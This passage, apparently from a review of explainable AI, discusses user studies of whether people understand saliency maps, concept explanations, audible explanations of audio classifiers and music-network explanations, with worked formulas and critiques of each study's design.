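Importance scores also led to more varied reasoning, some of it mistaken. One student decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever vinegar was more important than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained. From the main experiment, the researchers estimated that participants used this strategy in only 3–7% of sessions, but ignored the importance scores in 22–35% of sessions even when the scores were on the screen.

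These estimates come from a model of human memory that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to each participant's answers. It assumes that people predict the output for a new case $x$ from similar cases they remember, and gives each remembered case $x'$ the weight

$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x, x')}\,(\Delta t)^{-0.5}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two cases, $\alpha$ is how much that difference matters to the person, and $\Delta t$ is the time since they saw $x'$. A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar case from one minute ago. Simulated participants who forgot more cases made worse predictions. This fits Hase and Bansal's suggestion about memory, but it is a result about simulated people.

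Baer and colleagues designed a task in which people could not work out the output from general knowledge or from the explanation alone. Their 200 participants saw lines with random ups and downs. Each line also had either an added peak, which put it in class A, or an added valley, which put it in class B. A heatmap marked where the added feature was, but participants had to look at the line to see whether it was a peak or a valley, and nobody told them that this determined the class. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

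The researchers created the classes and heatmaps themselves instead of using a trained model, so they could make an explanation less faithful by a known amount by shifting the highlighted region sideways. When the region fully overlapped the added feature, participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 85% overlap, accuracy was 62.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. With 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy fell to 54.4% and 52.5%, which were clearly worse than with full overlap but similar to each other.

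Surprisingly little error made the heatmaps nearly useless. With a 70% overlap, the highlighted region still covered 21 of the 30 points in the peak or valley. But participants had to work out the rule from a series of examples, and a consistent rule is harder to find when part of each highlighted region is irrelevant.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed when the heatmaps were fully correct: some predicted most outputs correctly, while others did little better than guessing. When the overlap was 70% or 55%, nobody scored above 75%. More faithful explanations therefore helped mainly by letting more people discover the rule. The test partly measures skill at solving puzzles, and people might do much better if someone told them what kind of pattern to look for.

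### Reading highlighted images

People must decide what a saliency map marks before they can learn anything from it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested this with 90 people and Grad-CAM maps from an image network. For each of 60 images, every participant saw nine versions of one map with different display settings and selected those that captured an object in the image, such as a polar bear. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that either showed or hid each part of the image.

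A common way to score such a map automatically is to compare the highlighted area $S$ with the object's area $G$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Intersection over union is the area that the map and the object share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the object covers 100 pixels. A map that highlights the whole object and 300 pixels of background scores 100/400, or 0.25. A map that highlights only 25 pixels, all inside the object, also scores 0.25. Zhao and colleagues found that participants tolerated the first kind of error more, accepting an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when a map covered too much and 2.4 when it covered too little.

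This leniency could let a network's shortcut go unnoticed. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them, a faithful map may cover both the cow and the grass, and many people will accept it as a map of the cow. The display format also matters. Among maps that covered too much, participants accepted 4.2 versions with contour lines, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks, probably because a mask can't show that some highlighted areas matter less than others. However, participants judged only whether the map fitted the object, not what the network had relied on.

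Müller and colleagues, at the Dresden University of Technology, tested whether people can recognise a scene from the highlighted regions alone. They used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out everything except the most important 5% of each. Grad-CAM and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of an image, each selected that 5% from the same network's outputs. For comparison, the researchers also used the parts an earlier group of people had looked at most, and the parts that group had outlined as important.

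In the stricter of two experiments, 24 participants read a word such as "lighthouse", saw one of the pieces, and said whether the two matched. Half of the words were wrong and named the most similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows how often participants made a mistake. Random answers would be wrong half the time.

| Who or what chose the piece | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
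|---|---|---|---|
| People's eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| People's outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Which method was easier to read depended on the image. Grad-CAM often showed only the bottom of a lighthouse, but in dining rooms it tended to pick the dishes on the table. XRAI captured lighthouses well, but in rooms it often picked a chair seat or a dark computer screen, which could be found almost anywhere. A study that used only photographs of single objects would have favoured XRAI.

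Müller and colleagues then gave the same pieces to the network and checked whether the right category was among its five most likely answers. For lighthouses and windmills, the network succeeded on 80% of the pieces that people had outlined, 50% of XRAI's and 30% of Grad-CAM's. For offices and dining rooms, it failed on every piece, including those meant to explain its own outputs. People were wrong on only 6% of Grad-CAM's pieces of those rooms.

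These percentages aren't directly comparable, because people only had to accept or reject one word, while the network chose among 365 categories and had never learned to handle images that were 95% black. But the results show that a region can be informative to a person without being enough for the network. The network recognised 35% of lighthouses and windmills from the scattered spots that eye movements produced and 80% from the outlined areas, whereas people did equally well with both.

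After finishing one of the two matching experiments, 32 of the participants rated how well each piece showed its category, and their ratings largely followed the error rates. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This difference makes sense because people can see whether a piece of a photograph looks like a lighthouse, but Baer and colleagues' participants had no way to see whether a heatmap marked the right part of a jagged line.

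### Naming what the picture shows

Even a clear heatmap leaves it to the reader to say what the highlighted region contains. *ConEx*, a method that Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, introduced, tries to add this by linking regions to concepts such as "yellow beak". It collects image pieces that show a concept and pieces that show other concepts, and subtracts the network's average activity for the second set from its average activity for the first. The result is a direction that represents the concept inside the network, which the method uses to find the concept in new images. To measure how much concept $k$ matters for an image $x$, it hides the matching region and computes, apart from a small constant in the denominator,

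$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } k)}{p(x)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the class. If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak gets a weight of 0.25.

People could usually tell apart the concepts that ConEx produced. In one test, 58 people saw an image with one highlighted concept and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with an older method called ACE, and 34% with another called MCD, compared with 20% for guessing.

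This test did not measure forward simulation, because participants didn't have to predict the network's output. Someone could match every beak correctly without knowing whether beaks affect that output. Elisha and colleagues also compared ConEx only with other concept methods in this test, so it doesn't show whether people understand concepts better than ordinary saliency maps.

### When the explanation is wrong

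Wrong explanations do the most harm when people can't check them against their own knowledge. Müller and colleagues cite two studies (Chu et al., 2020; Nguyen et al., 2021) in which saliency maps did not help people classify images. It made no difference whether the maps marked highly relevant or completely irrelevant areas, probably because participants could see the whole image and judge for themselves.

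Harder tasks gave a different result. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with the help of an AI system. Incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm when people classified architectural styles with written explanations. Their participants also did worse afterwards when they worked alone, apparently because they had learned something false about architecture.

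These results don't show what participants believed about the model. Participants may have done worse because they trusted the system too much or too little, without forming any view of how it worked. The studies of trust that Baer and colleagues review are also mixed. In some, explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while in others, nonsensical or inaccurate explanations lowered it. This may be because people notice nonsense but miss plausible errors.

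Baer and colleagues came closer to measuring false beliefs by asking participants which pattern separated the two classes. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 14 correctly named the peaks and valleys, 31 named a wrong pattern, such as the overall trend, and six named no pattern in the data. Some of those who named a wrong pattern had still predicted the outputs accurately. With an overlap of 85%, 17 of 51 named the right pattern and 25 a wrong one. Many people formed a false belief even when the explanation was fully correct, so a developer can't prevent misunderstanding just by choosing a more faithful method.

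Jeyakumar and colleagues showed participants two explanations of the same output in every question, and these must often have conflicted. But the researchers asked only which was better, so their results can't show whether the conflict made anyone doubt the network, or whether people picked the explanation that matched their expectations. To find out, an experiment would have to give some people one explanation and others two that conflict, then measure how often each group follows the network when it is right and when it is wrong.

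### Explanations in words

A language model can turn a chart of scores into a few sentences, so readers don't have to learn what the bars mean. Sentences were popular in the driving experiment, which suggests that people would welcome this. They also helped participants reject bad advice more often than highlighted images did. But a stray word like "weather" is easy to spot in a sentence, and Silva and colleagues had told people to look for such words. A language model's sentences about real scores would contain no agreed warning sign, and they could include reasons that the scores don't support.

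Prose explanations also have the same limits as the scores they are based on. In the earlier credit example, a language model might write, clearly and accurately, "Your two years in your current job contributed 10 of your 13 points." The applicant could still take this as advice to stay a third year, which would add no points.

A test of understanding would catch this mistake by asking what happens if the applicant stays another year. Researchers call this kind of test counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare feature attributions in words with the reasons that language models give for their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions before and after they read its explanation, and measures

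$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

A gain near zero can mean that the explanation was useless, or that people could already predict the answers. A negative gain means that the explanation misled them. Researchers would also need to show another group the same scores as a chart to find out what prose adds. Without that comparison, the case for rewriting attributions as prose is based mainly on people's preferences.

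### How much help participants had, and who they were

Participants in the prediction experiments got practice and feedback, which most people who receive an explanation do not. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants practised on ten cases in each session and learned the model's answer after each one. Baer and colleagues gave their participants 20 practice cases with feedback, and the group with fully correct heatmaps was doing better than chance by the seventh. None of the other groups clearly did so at any point in practice. A customer who asks why a company refused them a contract gets one explanation of one decision, with no practice cases to help them interpret it.

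The researchers also screened out people who struggled. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people, a third of those who took part, because they failed questions about how to read the display. This suits a study of how people reason with a chart they can read, but the results don't cover people who can't read it, who may need help most. Zhao and colleagues required participants to pass a test on four easy maps, and Baer and colleagues turned away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice.

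Most samples were also better educated than the general public. Everyone in Baer and colleagues' study had at least a bachelor's degree, and 66 of the 200 reported a technical background. Zhao and colleagues recruited college students and graduates, and most of the people in the driving experiments were university students. Bin Rawshan and colleagues set no educational requirement for their main experiment, but they used only five features, far fewer than many real models have. People would probably do worse than these participants if they had less practice, saw more features and were not screened.

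## Experiments with listeners: heatmaps, sounds and musical terms

When an explanation is played as sound, people don't have to read a spectrogram, but they still have to work out what the explanation means. For example, someone may recognise a voice in a fragment of a song without learning why the network detected singing. Jeyakumar and colleagues did not test explanations of this kind. Other researchers have, but most asked listeners to rate the sound rather than predict the network's output.

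### Turning a heatmap into sound

Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues (2024) tested prediction in *AudioMNIST*, the journal version of the study of spoken digits described earlier. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score every point of a waveform, then made an audible heatmap by computing

$$h_t = x_t \cdot \max(R_t, 0)$$

where $x_t$ is the air pressure at time $t$ and $R_t$ is the relevance of that point. Points that counted against the output become silent, and points with high relevance become louder than the rest. For example, a waveform of (0.5, −0.5, 0.4) with relevance scores of (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (1, 0, 0.2).

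Multiplying a waveform by its relevance can add frequencies that were not in the recording, because relevance can change from one point of the waveform to the next. If a voice contains a tone at 200 hertz and the relevance rises and falls 50 times a second, the audible heatmap also contains tones at 150 and 250 hertz. The heatmap can therefore sound quite different from the original with some parts turned down, and listeners may mistake the added roughness for a clue.

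In the user study, 40 people tried to predict the output of a digit classifier for 20 clips in four formats, which included the plain recording as well as visual and audible explanations. Becker and colleagues scored the predictions with two measures:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

$$\text{markedness} = \text{precision} + \text{negative predictive value} - 1$$

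Informedness measures how closely people's answers follow the network's output, and combines sensitivity and specificity. For the digit nine, sensitivity is the share of the network's "nine" outputs that a person predicts, and specificity is the share of its other outputs for which the person does not answer "nine". Markedness measures how reliable the answers are, and combines precision and negative predictive value. Precision is the share of the person's "nine" answers that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of their other answers for which the network's output was not "nine". Informedness and markedness both range from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average.

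Suppose the network outputs "nine" for 20 of 100 clips. A participant answers "nine" for 40 clips and is right about 10 of them. Sensitivity is 10/20 and specificity is 50/80, so informedness is 0.125. Precision is 10/40 and negative predictive value is 50/60, so markedness is about 0.08.

When the network misclassified a clip, people predicted its output better from audible explanations than from visual ones, but informedness was only 0.12 and markedness 0.10. In a task with two equally common outputs, an informedness of 0.12 would mean 56% correct answers. The sounds therefore gave people some information about the network's mistakes that the pictures did not, but usually not enough to tell which digit the network had reported.

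For clips that the network got right, people did better with the plain recording. They only had to recognise the digit in these clips, and an audible heatmap probably makes that harder.

The study also doesn't show how non-experts would do, because the participants came from the researchers' own department and all of them knew of explainable AI. They may have understood better than most people what a relevance score means and why the clips sounded so odd.

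### Comparing one voice with another

Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, came closer to testing the general public with a study of emotional speech. They built a network called RexNet that sorts short voice clips into eight emotions, such as happy, sad and fearful. The clips came from 24 actors who read fixed sentences, so the words gave no hint of the emotion. RexNet can explain an output with a heatmap, other voice clips, or a list of vocal cues.

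The heatmap is a coloured bar aligned with the words of the sentence, which is easier to follow than a spectrogram. To make it more specific, Zhang and Lim reduced the score of any part of the sound that also supported another emotion:

$$\text{score} = s_y\,(1 - s_\gamma)$$

Here $s_y$ is the importance of that part for the emotion the network predicted, and $s_\gamma$ is its importance for the comparison emotion. If a sound scores 0.8 for "sad" and 0.5 for "calm", its score in the comparison is 0.4. If it scores 0 for "calm", its score stays at 0.8.

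The comparison clips let people hear the same actor say the same sentence with a different emotion. Zhang and Lim first tried to generate these clips by changing the emotion of the original recording. But a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips, compared with 12.5% by chance, so they used real recordings in the experiments.

The cues show whether the clip is lower than, similar to or higher than each comparison clip in shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and proportion of pauses. For example, sad speech in this dataset is usually quieter than happy speech and has more pauses. RexNet predicted the cues correctly 71.9% of the time.

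The explanations are not purely post hoc, because Zhang and Lim trained RexNet together with the parts that produce the cues. RexNet also uses the cue differences to reach its final output. It identified 78.5% of emotions correctly, compared with 75.7% for a similar network without the explanation parts.

In a preliminary study, 14 people from a university mailing list thought aloud as they used the explanations. Many found the comparison clips intuitive, though one used them to settle on the wrong emotion. The heatmap caused more confusion. Some highlights covered the gaps between words, and one participant thought the colours showed changes in the speaker's tone. Participants sometimes disagreed with the cues. One heard a difference in speed between a happy clip and a surprised one that the system described as similar. Others relied on features the cues left out, such as a rising tone at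 the end of a sentence.

Zhang and Lim then recruited 175 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 14 who never played a clip. All had passed a screening test on hearing the words, reading the heatmap and recognising easy differences between voices. Each person saw one type of explanation or none. They practised on eight clips with feedback and then labelled 16 more without feedback. They never saw the network's output before answering, because people in a pilot study tended to copy it.

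Participants could divide their answer among several emotions, and Zhang and Lim measured the share given to the correct one. The table compares each group with the group that had no explanation. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. Because they ran many tests, Zhang and Lim counted only p-values below 0.005 as clear evidence.

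| Explanation | Better decisions? | Rated more helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | No clear difference | Weak evidence (p = 0.044) |
| Comparison clips | Weak evidence (p = 0.016) | Yes |
| Comparison clips and cues | Yes (p = 0.0007) | Yes |
| Heatmap, comparison clips and cues | No clear difference | Yes |

People who had all three explanations found them helpful but did not make clearly better decisions than people who had none. Zhang and Lim suggest that the heatmap confused or distracted them, and one participant was unsure how to apply so much information. Zhang and Lim conclude that adding a heatmap cancels the benefit of the clips and cues. This may be true, but the paper reports comparisons only with the group that had no explanation. With about 32 people in each group, one group's improvement could be statistically significant and another's not, even if the two groups hardly differed.

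A more serious problem is that the experiment can't separate understanding the network from recognising emotions. Zhang and Lim used only clips that the network had classified correctly, so the network's output was always the emotion the actor had portrayed. The comparison clips were also real recordings, which would help someone recognise an emotion even without a network to explain. One participant described listening to the clips for each likely emotion and choosing the closest match, which requires no knowledge of RexNet.

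Adding clips that the network gets wrong would distinguish people who match voices from people who understand how the network responds to pitch and loudness. If an actor sounds angry and the network labels the clip "happy", someone matching voices will answer "angry", while someone who understands the network may predict "happy". Zhang and Lim also selected clips with coherent explanations, because they wanted to compare formats. Clips and cues may therefore help less in ordinary use, where some explanations are wrong or contradict one another.

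### Isolating the important sound

A simpler kind of listenable explanation plays only the part of the recording that mattered to the network's decision. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, give the example of an alarm detector in a house. To check why the detector went off, a resident should be able to hear the alarm without the dog and the crying baby in the background.

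Playing the highlighted part of an ordinary heatmap often doesn't achieve this. Parekh and colleagues tried it on a rooster's call mixed with loud noise. The map marked the right frequencies, but its smooth edges let through so much noise that the result was not very useful to listen to. A blurred outline around an object in a photograph causes less trouble because a viewer can still see the object.

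Their own method starts by learning a dictionary of sound patterns. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram $X$ as a product of two tables of numbers that are zero or positive:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of frequencies, such as the overtones of a siren, and each row of $H$ records when and how strongly one pattern occurs. A second network then reads the internal activity of the classifier and estimates $H$ for a new recording. Training requires its estimate to reconstruct the recording, and a weighted sum of the pattern strengths to reproduce the classifier's output. The relevance of pattern $k$ to that output is

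$$r_k = \frac{z_k\theta_k}{\max_l |z_l\theta_l|}$$

where $z_k$ is the overall strength of the pattern and $\theta_k$ is its weight for the reported class. If three patterns contribute 4, 2 and 0.2, their relevance is 1, 0.5 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the explanation plays the first two together and drops the third.

The explanation depends on how well the second network imitates the classifier. On a set of 50 everyday sounds, the two agreed on the top class only 65.7% of the time. Still, removing the patterns the second network selected lowered the classifier's probability for the reported class by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number of random patterns hardly changed it.

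Parekh and colleagues had 15 listeners compare their method, Listen to Interpret, with SoundLIME on recordings of street noise from New York. Each listener got ten clips, the class the classifier had assigned to each, and both explanations. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation corresponded to the part of the recording associated with that class. Listeners preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, and SoundLIME for machinery impacts. They had no clear preference for the other classes.

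They preferred the sounds that the method could separate well from the background. Engines and saws resemble street noise, so their patterns are harder to isolate. SoundLIME could not separate overlapping sounds in this test because it divided each recording only into half-second stretches.

These ratings measure whether listeners could hear the named sound, not whether the classifier had relied on it. Parekh and colleagues used only clips in which the reported class was correct and audible. A program that extracted barking from any recording, without access to the classifier, would have got high ratings for dogs. Like the edge detector in the tests on images, it would not explain the classifier's decisions. Parekh and colleagues note that an understandable explanation isn't necessarily faithful and that researchers should test understandability and faithfulness separately.

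Listenable explanations may be more useful when the classifier is wrong. In one example, the classifier mistook a crying baby for a car horn, and the explanation sounded like a horn. A listener could learn from this that part of the cry resembles a horn, which a label or heatmap would not convey. The listening test did not include such cases.

### Sound quality and faithfulness

L-MAC, a later method, drops the dictionary of patterns. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a second network to produce a mask, which determines how much of each point in the spectrogram to keep. Apart from details of notation, training minimises

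$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,d\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{in}})\big) - \lambda_{\text{out}}\,d\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ is the explanation, meaning the sound that the mask keeps, $x_{\text{out}}$ is the sound it removes, and $d$ measures how much two outputs of the classifier differ. The kept sound should produce nearly the same output as the full recording, and the removed sound should produce a different one. The last term, $R$, penalises masks that keep too much. The three $\lambda$ values set the balance between these aims.

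Further training, called fine-tuning, makes some explanations sound more like the clean recording. It applies only when the mask already resembles the recording closely enough, and a stricter version requires a closer resemblance.

Fifteen people rated explanations of nine recordings, each a mixture of two sounds. Four recordings came from the Listen to Interpret website and five were new. The last column of the table comes from a separate test without listeners, on a larger set of mixtures. It shows how often the classifier predicted the same class from the explanation alone.

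| Method | Rating, website examples | Rating, new mixtures | Same class from the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 | 35% |
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 81% |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 | 70% |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned (stricter) | 63.7 | 67.2 | 74% |

Fine-tuning raised the ratings slightly but lowered the share of explanations that preserved the classifier's output. With so few listeners and recordings, the rating differences among the three versions of L-MAC could be due to chance. A developer who chose the version with the highest rating would still be choosing a less faithful one.

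Listeners saw the reported class and rated how well the explanation matched it, but they also had instructions to pay attention to audio quality. A score of 67 could therefore mean that the explanation contained the right sound with some distortion, or a clean sound that was partly wrong. The ratings also can't show whether anyone understood the classifier better.

The faithfulness scores also need some caution, because L-MAC is trained to produce explanations that preserve the classifier's output, which is what the last column measures. This gives it an advantage over methods with other aims. In its favour, L-MAC's masks changed when Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed, although it had passed the same kind of test on images.

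*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) improved the sound by producing a waveform directly. L-MAC alters the loudness of each frequency but reuses the timing of the original waves, which causes audible distortion. LMAC-TD avoids this with parts of SepFormer, a network designed to separate overlapping voices. A setting called $\alpha$ controls what information it uses to make the explanation. At 1 it uses only the classifier's internal activity for that recording, and at 0 only the recording itself.

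Nineteen people rated explanations of nine clips, again giving a single score for both audio quality and how well the explanation matched the reported class. They rated LMAC-TD above both versions of L-MAC when $\alpha$ was 1 or 0.75. When $\alpha$ was 0, LMAC-TD received nothing from the classifier about the clip it was explaining, but listeners still rated it about as highly as the original L-MAC. LMAC-TD had learned during training which sounds the classifier responds to, and at this setting its explanations of mixtures preserved the reported class 82% of the time.

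To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask a question that listeners can't answer just from hearing a clean recording of a dog. They could play a mixture of a dog and a baby along with the explanation, then ask what the classifier would report if the dog were silent. A comparison group could instead hear the dog isolated by an ordinary separation program. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from hearing the sounds separately, not from information about the classifier.

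### What music listeners have tested

There is little direct evidence on whether people understand explanations of music networks. The closest studies mainly test explanations of why a service recommended a song, not of which sounds a network relied on.

*Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a user study with four types of explanation:

- a bar chart comparing a song's popularity, happiness, energy and danceability with those of songs the user liked
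- a percentage showing how well the song matched the user's taste
- a scatter plot of the recommended songs on the same four qualities
- the song in the user's playlist that had led to the recommendation

People with little musical expertise preferred simple explanations. People who scored low on the personality trait of openness preferred fewer types of explanation, especially bar charts. People preferred to see all the explanations at once, whether or not they enjoyed demanding thinking.

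These preferences are not evidence that listeners understood the explanations. The link with musical expertise is still useful to designers, because someone can be an expert in music but not in machine learning. A pianist may want to know which chord affected a recommendation, while another listener may only want to hear a similar song.

*Explainability in Music Recommender Systems* (2022), another survey, reports that user studies have found visual explanations make recommendations easier to understand, while sentences and explanations based on friends' tastes are more persuasive. The survey points out that someone may try an artist because a friend likes them and then not enjoy the music. If a service measured success by how many people pressed play, it could favour persuasive explanations from which listeners learn little about how it chooses songs.

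An older experiment, *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), was designed to separate these effects. Its 237 participants used a web application that recommended musicians and explained each recommendation by showing which of their Facebook friends liked the musician. Participants first chose at least 30 artists they did not know, to limit the effect of prior knowledge. The researchers used music partly because people can listen to an unfamiliar artist in a few minutes and then rate what they heard. They could then compare the appeal of an explanation with the listener's opinion of the music. The same design would suit a test of newer explanations, but these friend-based explanations did not concern a neural network.

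Sounds can also explain recommendations. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* notes that Melchiorre et al. adapted audioLIME to do this. A listener could hear, for example, that the vocals had raised a song's score. To test whether this helps, researchers could ask listeners, with and without the explanation, which of two new songs the system would recommend.

### Explaining music in familiar terms

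Other researchers have tried to describe what a network responds to in words or notes that musicians and listeners already use. These explanations need tests of whether the network relies on what the term describes and whether people understand the term as the developers intended. Most published tests check only the network. Even for audioLIME, whose explanations consist of familiar instruments, the strongest support came from a test with a planted shortcut rather than a test with listeners.

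Haunschmid, Chowdhury and Widmer (2019), in *Two-level Explanations in Music Emotion Recognition*, explain the emotion that a network assigns to a piece of music in two steps. The network first estimates seven qualities that most people can hear without training, such as melodiousness, rhythmic complexity and articulation (how detached the notes sound). It then calculates each emotion as a weighted sum:

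$$e = b + \sum_m w_m q_m$$

where $q_m$ is the strength of quality $m$, $w_m$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The contribution of a quality is its weight times its strength. If articulation has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.6 for energy, it adds 3 to the energy score. This step is exact, because the network itself uses the formula.

The second step uses LIME to find the parts of the spectrogram that affect each quality. Haunschmid and colleagues divided the spectrogram into about 300 segments and selected 30 to 60 of them. They then made those segments louder or quieter in the original recording so a listener could hear the difference.

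In their one example, the network gave a clip a high score for energy, mainly because of its articulation, and the louder segments were the drums. The researchers did not test the explanation on other listeners. They remark that this result is probably not very useful in itself, since people already have an intuitive idea of articulation. The explanation might be more useful if the network were wrong, for example if it mistook crackle on an old record for detached notes. But the first step would still give "articulation" as the reason, and a listener who skipped the second step would be misled.

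Written music allows more precise explanations, because a program can change a single note. *MUSE-Explainer* (Hilaire, Karystinaios and Widmer, 2025) explains a network that finds cadences, the chord progressions that end musical phrases, by searching for a small edit to the score that changes the network's answer. It can change a note's pitch, starting time or length, or add or remove a note. Users can look at the edited score and play it back.

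In one passage by Mozart, the network no longer detected a cadence after the program removed a note held over from the previous chord. A musician can learn something specific about the network from this edit. Other edits are harder to interpret. Hilaire and colleagues point out that if adding a note changes the network's output, the new note might have broken up a chord or had some other effect.

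The method is also much better at removing cadences from the network's output than at adding them. In tests on five Mozart piano sonatas, removal succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the settings, but addition succeeded in only 8% to 32%. The experiments did not involve listeners. People without musical training might hear that two versions differ but not know what a cadence is, so they would need an explanation of the output as well as the edit.

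In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) add named cues, such as loudness, pitch and breathiness, to heatmaps of networks that recognise emotions in speech. Their program selects the five most important stretches of a recording, each 0.15 seconds long, and measures the cues in them. These cues resemble Zhang and Lim's, except that they describe what a heatmap highlights.

Nasr and colleagues checked whether the highlighted sounds matched what research on voices would predict, and no people took part in the evaluation. With one heatmap method, the highlighted parts of angry speech had an average loudness of 2.03 sones, a unit of perceived loudness, compared with 0.19 for sad speech. Angry speech is usually louder throughout, so we can learn little about the heatmap from this difference. It is more informative to compare the highlighted parts with the whole recording. In angry speech,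 they were louder than the recording's average, as expected, but lower in pitch, although the researchers' own table associates anger with high pitch.

Even a perfect match would not show that the explanation was faithful, because a network may recognise anger by something experts would not expect, such as background noise. Nasr and colleagues argue that mismatched cues in misclassified clips support their method because the explanation exposes the network's error. It may, but an unfaithful heatmap could also produce mismatched cues.

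### Words for the inside of a network

Some methods name what individual units inside an audio network respond to. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) collects the recordings that activate a unit most strongly. One language model describes each recording, and another summarises what they have in common, which might be "high-pitched, repetitive sounds". The method then compares this summary with a summary of the recordings that activate the unit least, to remove details that would fit any recording.

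Each unit in the last layer stands for one class of sound, so its correct description is known. One version of the method chose the correct class for all 50 units of one network, but for only 58% of the units of a less accurate network. Nobody knows the correct description for units in the middle of a network, so Wu and colleagues relied on human judgment for those.

Wu and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the answers were unsatisfactory even though participants had instructions and examples. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to say precisely what a group of sounds has in common. They then rated the descriptions of 120 units themselves, and the summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5 for how well they described most of the recordings. These ratings, like the researchers' own judgments of heatmaps in the Parkinson's speech study, are not evidence about outside users.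 The failed trial suggests that non-experts might also struggle to check whether such a description is right.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were related to the network's output. When they switched off the units whose summaries mentioned a certain sound, such as water drops, the first network's confidence in that class fell by an average of 10.7 on the study's scale, while its confidence in the other classes fell by 6.8. The descriptions therefore helped to find units that mattered more for the named sound, but those units also affected many other sounds.

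*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* applies a similar idea to two small music networks, one that recognises genres and one that recognises instruments. Das and Hitzler defined simple tags by measuring the sound. For example, a clip is "bright" if its average frequency is in the top quarter of the training data and "dark" if it is in the bottom quarter. A program then searches for a combination of tags, such as "bright and not rich", that fits the clips that a unit responds to strongly.

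Das and Hitzler accepted a description of a unit if at least five of ten new clips that fitted it strongly activated the unit. They then ran a statistical test on further clips. Descriptions of 7 of the 32 units in the genre network and 9 of the 32 in the instrument network passed both checks. Some agreement is to be expected, because the tags come from the same sound measurements that the networks take as input.

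The tags may not mean what a listener thinks, even though they look easier to understand than a spectrogram. Das and Hitzler describe them as proxies, and a musician might call a clip "rich" for reasons unrelated to the spread of its frequencies. Some descriptions, such as "crisp, and either loud and slow or not rich", are hard to follow even if every word is clear.

A description of a unit also doesn't explain why the network chose a genre. Someone who learns that a unit responds to soft, pure sounds still doesn't know whether that unit counts towards jazz or against it, or how much it contributed to the output for a particular song. Das and Hitzler leave it to future studies with audio experts to test whether the descriptions are understandable and useful in practice. Non-experts would need a separate test, since they may use words such as "crisp" and "mellow" differently from people who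 work with sound.
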